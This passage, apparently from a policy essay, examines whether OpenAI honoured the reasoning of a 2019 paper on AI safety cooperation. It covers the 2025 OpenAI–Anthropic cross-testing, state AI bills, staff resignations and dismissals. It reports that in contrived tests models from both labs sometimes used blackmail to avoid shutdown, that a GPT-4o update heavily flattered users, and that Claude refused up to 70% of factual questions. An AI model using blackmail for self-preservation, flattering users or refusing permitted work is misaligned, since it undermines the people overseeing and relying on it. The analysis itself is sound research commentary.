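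OpenAI came closer to mutual inspection in the summer of 2025, when it and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. The two companies published the results on 27 August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at prioritizing the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but somewhat worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's rules. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

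Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations that gave them a chance to misbehave. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. In contrived scenarios, models from both companies sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

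Both companies published findings that reflected badly on themselves, which helped build trust. They risked little, though, because the models were already on sale and neither company had to reveal an unreleased system or delay a launch. Their relationship also remained tense. At the start of August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing.

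OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second exchange. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce working within the company. None of these organizations is a competing developer. They may well be more independent judges than Anthropic, but their work gives OpenAI no information about how its rivals behave. In the 2019 model, a company's willingness to cooperate depends on that information.

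### From licensing to audits

Companies can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever it becomes expensive. This is one reason the 2019 paper included legal penalties among its incentives for high standards. OpenAI has reversed its position on such penalties twice.

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI models, and should require independent audits. No such bill was close to passing, so the proposal put little burden on OpenAI. The next year California's legislature passed SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut models down, and submit their risk assessments and safeguards to third-party audits. It would also have created a state agency to oversee them.

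OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, but Congress had no comparable bill near passage, so in practice the alternative to the state bill was no law at all.

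By March 2025 OpenAI had moved away from federal licensing as well. In its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it proposed that companies partner voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws, and cited competition with China as a reason. In May Altman told senators that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies release powerful models. This is hard to reconcile with his proposal two years earlier for a licensing agency.

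That August, California was considering SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047 that centred on transparency. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Without naming the bill, Lehane asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU code was a serious alternative because it is linked to binding law. The federal agreements were voluntary, yet signing one would have been enough to satisfy California law under Lehane's proposal.

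SB 53's supporters made an argument similar to the 2019 paper's. A California State Senate press release said the bill would create a level playing field by turning companies' voluntary commitments into law, which would make a careful company less vulnerable to being undercut by less careful rivals. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

OpenAI changed its position again in the public policy agenda it published in June 2026. It supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (OpenAI, 2026). It also asked Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models, and to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework existed. OpenAI had wanted relief from state laws in 2025 too, but now it accepted mandatory testing in exchange.

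SB 53 and the RAISE Act were already law by June, so it was easy for OpenAI to endorse them. Its support for SB 315 is better evidence of a change, because Illinois's governor did not sign that bill until July. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The breach had not triggered the law's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI wanted stronger security requirements throughout a model's development. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign's review from October 2026, adds that the company also asked for shutdown controls and independent audits. SB 1047 would have required both two years earlier. An expert told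 Fortune (2026) that preventing harm might be only part of OpenAI's intention. New rules can protect a large company from smaller competitors, but OpenAI has asked Congress to apply them only to a few well-funded laboratories.

Critics dispute OpenAI's record on audits. Axios reported that in September 2026 Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed to efforts by OpenAI to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts. The same month, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, listed the independent audits in Massachusetts's pending bill among the measures OpenAI had supported. Both accounts could be true if the company changed its position, but only its communications with Massachusetts legislators could settle the matter. Lehane admitted that OpenAI was now backing some California bills it had previously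 declined to endorse, and wrote that it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments.

Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund, has also opposed Bores. Brockman spent his own money, so his donations are not evidence of the company's policy.

### "An Alien Mind" and binding rules

On 6 September 2026, three days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published "An Alien Mind", an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until shared safety standards existed. Altman reposted the essay and called it important. Amodei called for a slowdown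 the same month, and Altman backed that call too.

OpenAI published a second post the same day, reporting that its research organisation now used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Constantin presented these numbers as evidence against the slowdown. But they are also consistent with Pachocki's worry about rapid progress, and they give an idea of how much speed OpenAI would have to give up.

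Pachocki was describing a collective action problem. A voluntary norm may not solve it, because a company that has slowed down can speed up again as soon as a rival gets ahead. Governments can reason the same way. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that the United States could not pause because China would not.

Three days after the essay, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. He wrote that companies should put a safety standard first if they could not meet it without slowing down. This was a large change from a year earlier, when he had been asking California to accept voluntary agreements as compliance.

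The specific bills Lehane endorsed are much narrower. Four California bills cover how independent safety assessors are designated, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of gene-synthesis orders. The legislature had already passed all four, and they awaited Newsom's decision. Lehane expected OpenAI to support federal proposals that materially raised safety standards, but he did not name one. None of the four state bills would let a government order a company to slow its research. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which came closer because it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

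## What do former staff and other critics conclude, and how strong is their case?

Many of OpenAI's critics use reasoning similar to the 2019 paper's, but they judge the company by its Charter, its safety promises or the precautions they think the technology needs. Felstead (2025) does cite the paper in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, but as theory rather than as a charge against OpenAI. He quotes its definition of a collective action problem alongside the stop-and-assist clause to explain why competition might distort any laboratory's safety decisions. His proposals concern antitrust law, because he thinks fear of a lawsuit may deter the joint safety work that Askell and colleagues recommended. The case that OpenAI acted against the paper therefore has to rest mostly on criticism made on other grounds.

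### Where the authors went

Askell and Clark left for Anthropic, which Clark co-founded in 2021. Askell became the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, she and her co-authors concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

Within months of the 2019 paper, Hadfield and Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would set safety goals and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. In 2023 Hadfield joined Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in calling for a national registry of large AI models. Both ideas address a weakness the paper had identified, that regulators lack the knowledge to write good rules for AI.

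Brundage stayed at OpenAI the longest. He resigned in October 2024 as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and OpenAI split up his team. The Obsolete Newsletter quotes him as saying that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. He left partly because the company's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive for him. He also argued that regulation could bring private interests closer to the public's, and that a zero-sum race against autocratic countries would make companies more likely to cut corners. In August 2026 he argued in the Guardian that companies can prepare for a slowdown.

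Brundage's views have stayed close to the paper's, but he did not say that OpenAI was less careful than its rivals. He called it an exciting place to work and welcomed its growing investment in safety culture. The newsletter's author suspects Brundage may have softened his criticism to avoid discouraging safety-minded people from joining, but offers only indirect evidence.

### Is the problem OpenAI or the race?

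Some former employees blame OpenAI itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined in 2022, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AGI approached. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI, even though refusing put his vested shares at risk. After the terms became public, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements.

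That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had badly reduced the group working on the dangers of AGI. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he put the loss at nearly half. The departures followed those of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who together had led its "superalignment" team. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". When Kokotajlo and others published a critical open letter in June 2024, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

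So many resignations suggest a serious loss of confidence, but they don't show that these researchers objected to the race itself. In July 2026, Leike and two others who left in 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, were working at Anthropic. OpenAI's co-founder John Schulman was chief scientist of another competitor, Thinking Machines. They may have moved because they thought their new employers were more careful, or for ordinary career reasons.

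David Robinson's criticism is harder to explain by a single dispute or manager. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In October 2026 he published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic. He described his former colleagues as hard-working people who try to make good choices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). But he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, and that the inevitable failures were becoming more dangerous as its models improved. He wanted safeguards closer to those of aviation and nuclear power.

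OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, which gives the reply some support. But the reply doesn't fully answer Robinson, because OpenAI paused Astra after the Hugging Face breach, and slowing down after a failure is still trial and error.

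Steven Adler, who led safety research and programmes for product launches during four years at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left. He blamed the race between laboratories, describing the industry as stuck in "a really bad equilibrium": even if one laboratory wants to develop AGI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing course alone, so Adler was describing mutual defection in the 2019 model. He hoped that companies would be candid about the regulation needed to stop it. Nolan's article includes no reply from OpenAI to Adler, but it reports that on the same day Altman promised to bring forward some releases in response to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

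By July 2026 many people still working at the companies accepted the same diagnosis. In their statement "Pacing the Frontier", they wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

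*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list, shows 1,134 signatories as of 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Clark signed, as did Pachocki and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore good evidence that people throughout the industry see a collective action problem, but it is poor evidence against OpenAI in particular because the company helped to write it and the text places the cause outside any one firm.

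### The October dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing".

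Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said it told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), she wrote that she had once had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove her access, and had reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident.

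OpenAI disputes this account. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it shared with NPR, OpenAI denied that it fires people for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information was involved and what the rules were at the time.

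Korbak and Balesni were doing work the 2019 paper recommended, opening a company to outside scrutiny and arranging joint commitments with rivals. If OpenAI dismissed them for doing it, other employees have a reason to avoid such work. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI named METR among its embedded assessors in November. Their claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak is harder to check, because frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it in public.

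### Did OpenAI break its word?

A critic who accuses OpenAI of breaking its word has to identify a definite promise and show that the company broke it. The 2019 paper is not such a promise, because it did not bind OpenAI. It also doesn't support the popular criticism of how hard OpenAI competes, since a company can compete hard and still meet the paper's standard by keeping up its investment in safety.

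The stop-and-assist clause was a real commitment, but critics have not shown that its conditions were met. OpenAI's reversals in its policy advice on licensing broke no promises, but they give people a reason to discount its later advice.

The best example is the promise OpenAI made to its superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. It disbanded the team the following May. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI could answer that the four years had not run out and that other teams continued the research, but it has not shown publicly that it spent the promised amount elsewhere.

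This promise is also relevant to the paper because it concerned investment in safety, but one team's share of computing power is only part of a company's safety work. To show that OpenAI defected in the paper's sense, critics would need figures for its total safety spending over time, which OpenAI does not publish.

### Did OpenAI help start the race?

Here the critics need evidence that other companies sped up because of OpenAI and took less care as a result. The best evidence is that ChatGPT pushed Google to speed up its product approvals. Still, it is fairer to say that OpenAI brought the race forward than that there would have been no race without it. Google already had its own chatbot technology, and OpenAI hurried partly because of reports that Anthropic was building a chatbot.

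Some critics make a similar charge against Anthropic's founders, several of whom helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Jared Kaplan and others also found that language models improve predictably with more size and training data, which gave every company a reason to spend more on larger models. The founders then created another competitor, and Armstrong and colleagues had found that an extra team can make a race more dangerous.

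Anthropic's defence is that a cautious company needs to be among the leaders to influence the rest of the industry. Its conduct in 2022 gives this argument mixed support. Anthropic held Claude back, as a careful company should, but the report of its chatbot still hurried OpenAI.

A common defence of OpenAI is that restraint by one company may only let others take the lead. That risk is real, since in the same episode Anthropic waited and OpenAI reached the public first. However, the defence works better for a company that is matching its rivals' speed than for one that moves before them, and OpenAI moved first with ChatGPT. Delay also doesn't always mean losing the lead, since OpenAI remained one of the strongest companies in the field after the Astra pause.

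### Would any company have done the same?

A more forgiving conclusion is that OpenAI behaved as the paper would lead one to expect of any company without outside enforcement. The evidence for this has to come from comparison. Other companies under similar pressure should behave in similar ways, and companies should behave differently when their incentives change. (Askell and colleagues made no predictions, so OpenAI's conduct can fit their theory without confirming a forecast.)

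Jacob Coxon, who signed "Pacing the Frontier" while working at Anthropic, criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI when he resigned, which counts against the idea that OpenAI alone is at fault. Anthropic also allowed itself to relax some safeguards in response to rivals six months before OpenAI did. But Coxon's criticism does not show that the two companies are equally careless, and NPR reported that the Hugging Face breach, which was OpenAI's failure, contributed to his resignation.

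But the companies have not always made the same choice. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training when Anthropic saw no need to. Competition alone cannot explain both differences. Leadership and culture must matter too, so Robinson's criticism may still be right.

There is less evidence about what happens when incentives change, but some emerged in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the US government made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Companies that say they cannot slow down alone slowed down when officials required it. But these were improvised restrictions on release, and they don't show that a government could slow research inside the companies.

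If competition leaves companies little choice, OpenAI deserves less blame for each hurried decision and more for opposing SB 1047, the California safety bill of 2024. In the earlier example, a penalty for defecting while the other company cooperated made mutual cooperation stable, so both companies could gain by supporting such a penalty. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was a reasonable objection to a state law. But no federal bill was close to passing, so a company that felt competition was forcing it to hurry had good reason to accept an imperfect state law.

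Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argues that competition can itself reward better alignment. In the paper's model, customers would then impose the penalty, so the state would not have to. His argument is plausible for faults that customers can see, such as those that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

Customer feedback rewarded worse alignment in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had given users' approval more weight in training, and people who tried the new version liked it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. After its release, the model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Customers also had no way to see how poorly OpenAI was monitoring its internal tests before the Hugging Face breach.

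The GPT-4o update does support another of OpenAI's arguments, that it learns things from public release that it cannot learn from private testing. Users exposed a problem that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI could reverse the change. Askell and colleagues, who approved of GPT-2's staged release, would probably have accepted this argument. It is much weaker when a company cannot undo the harm, the case that worried Robinson. It also does not excuse the Hugging Face breach, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the models privately.
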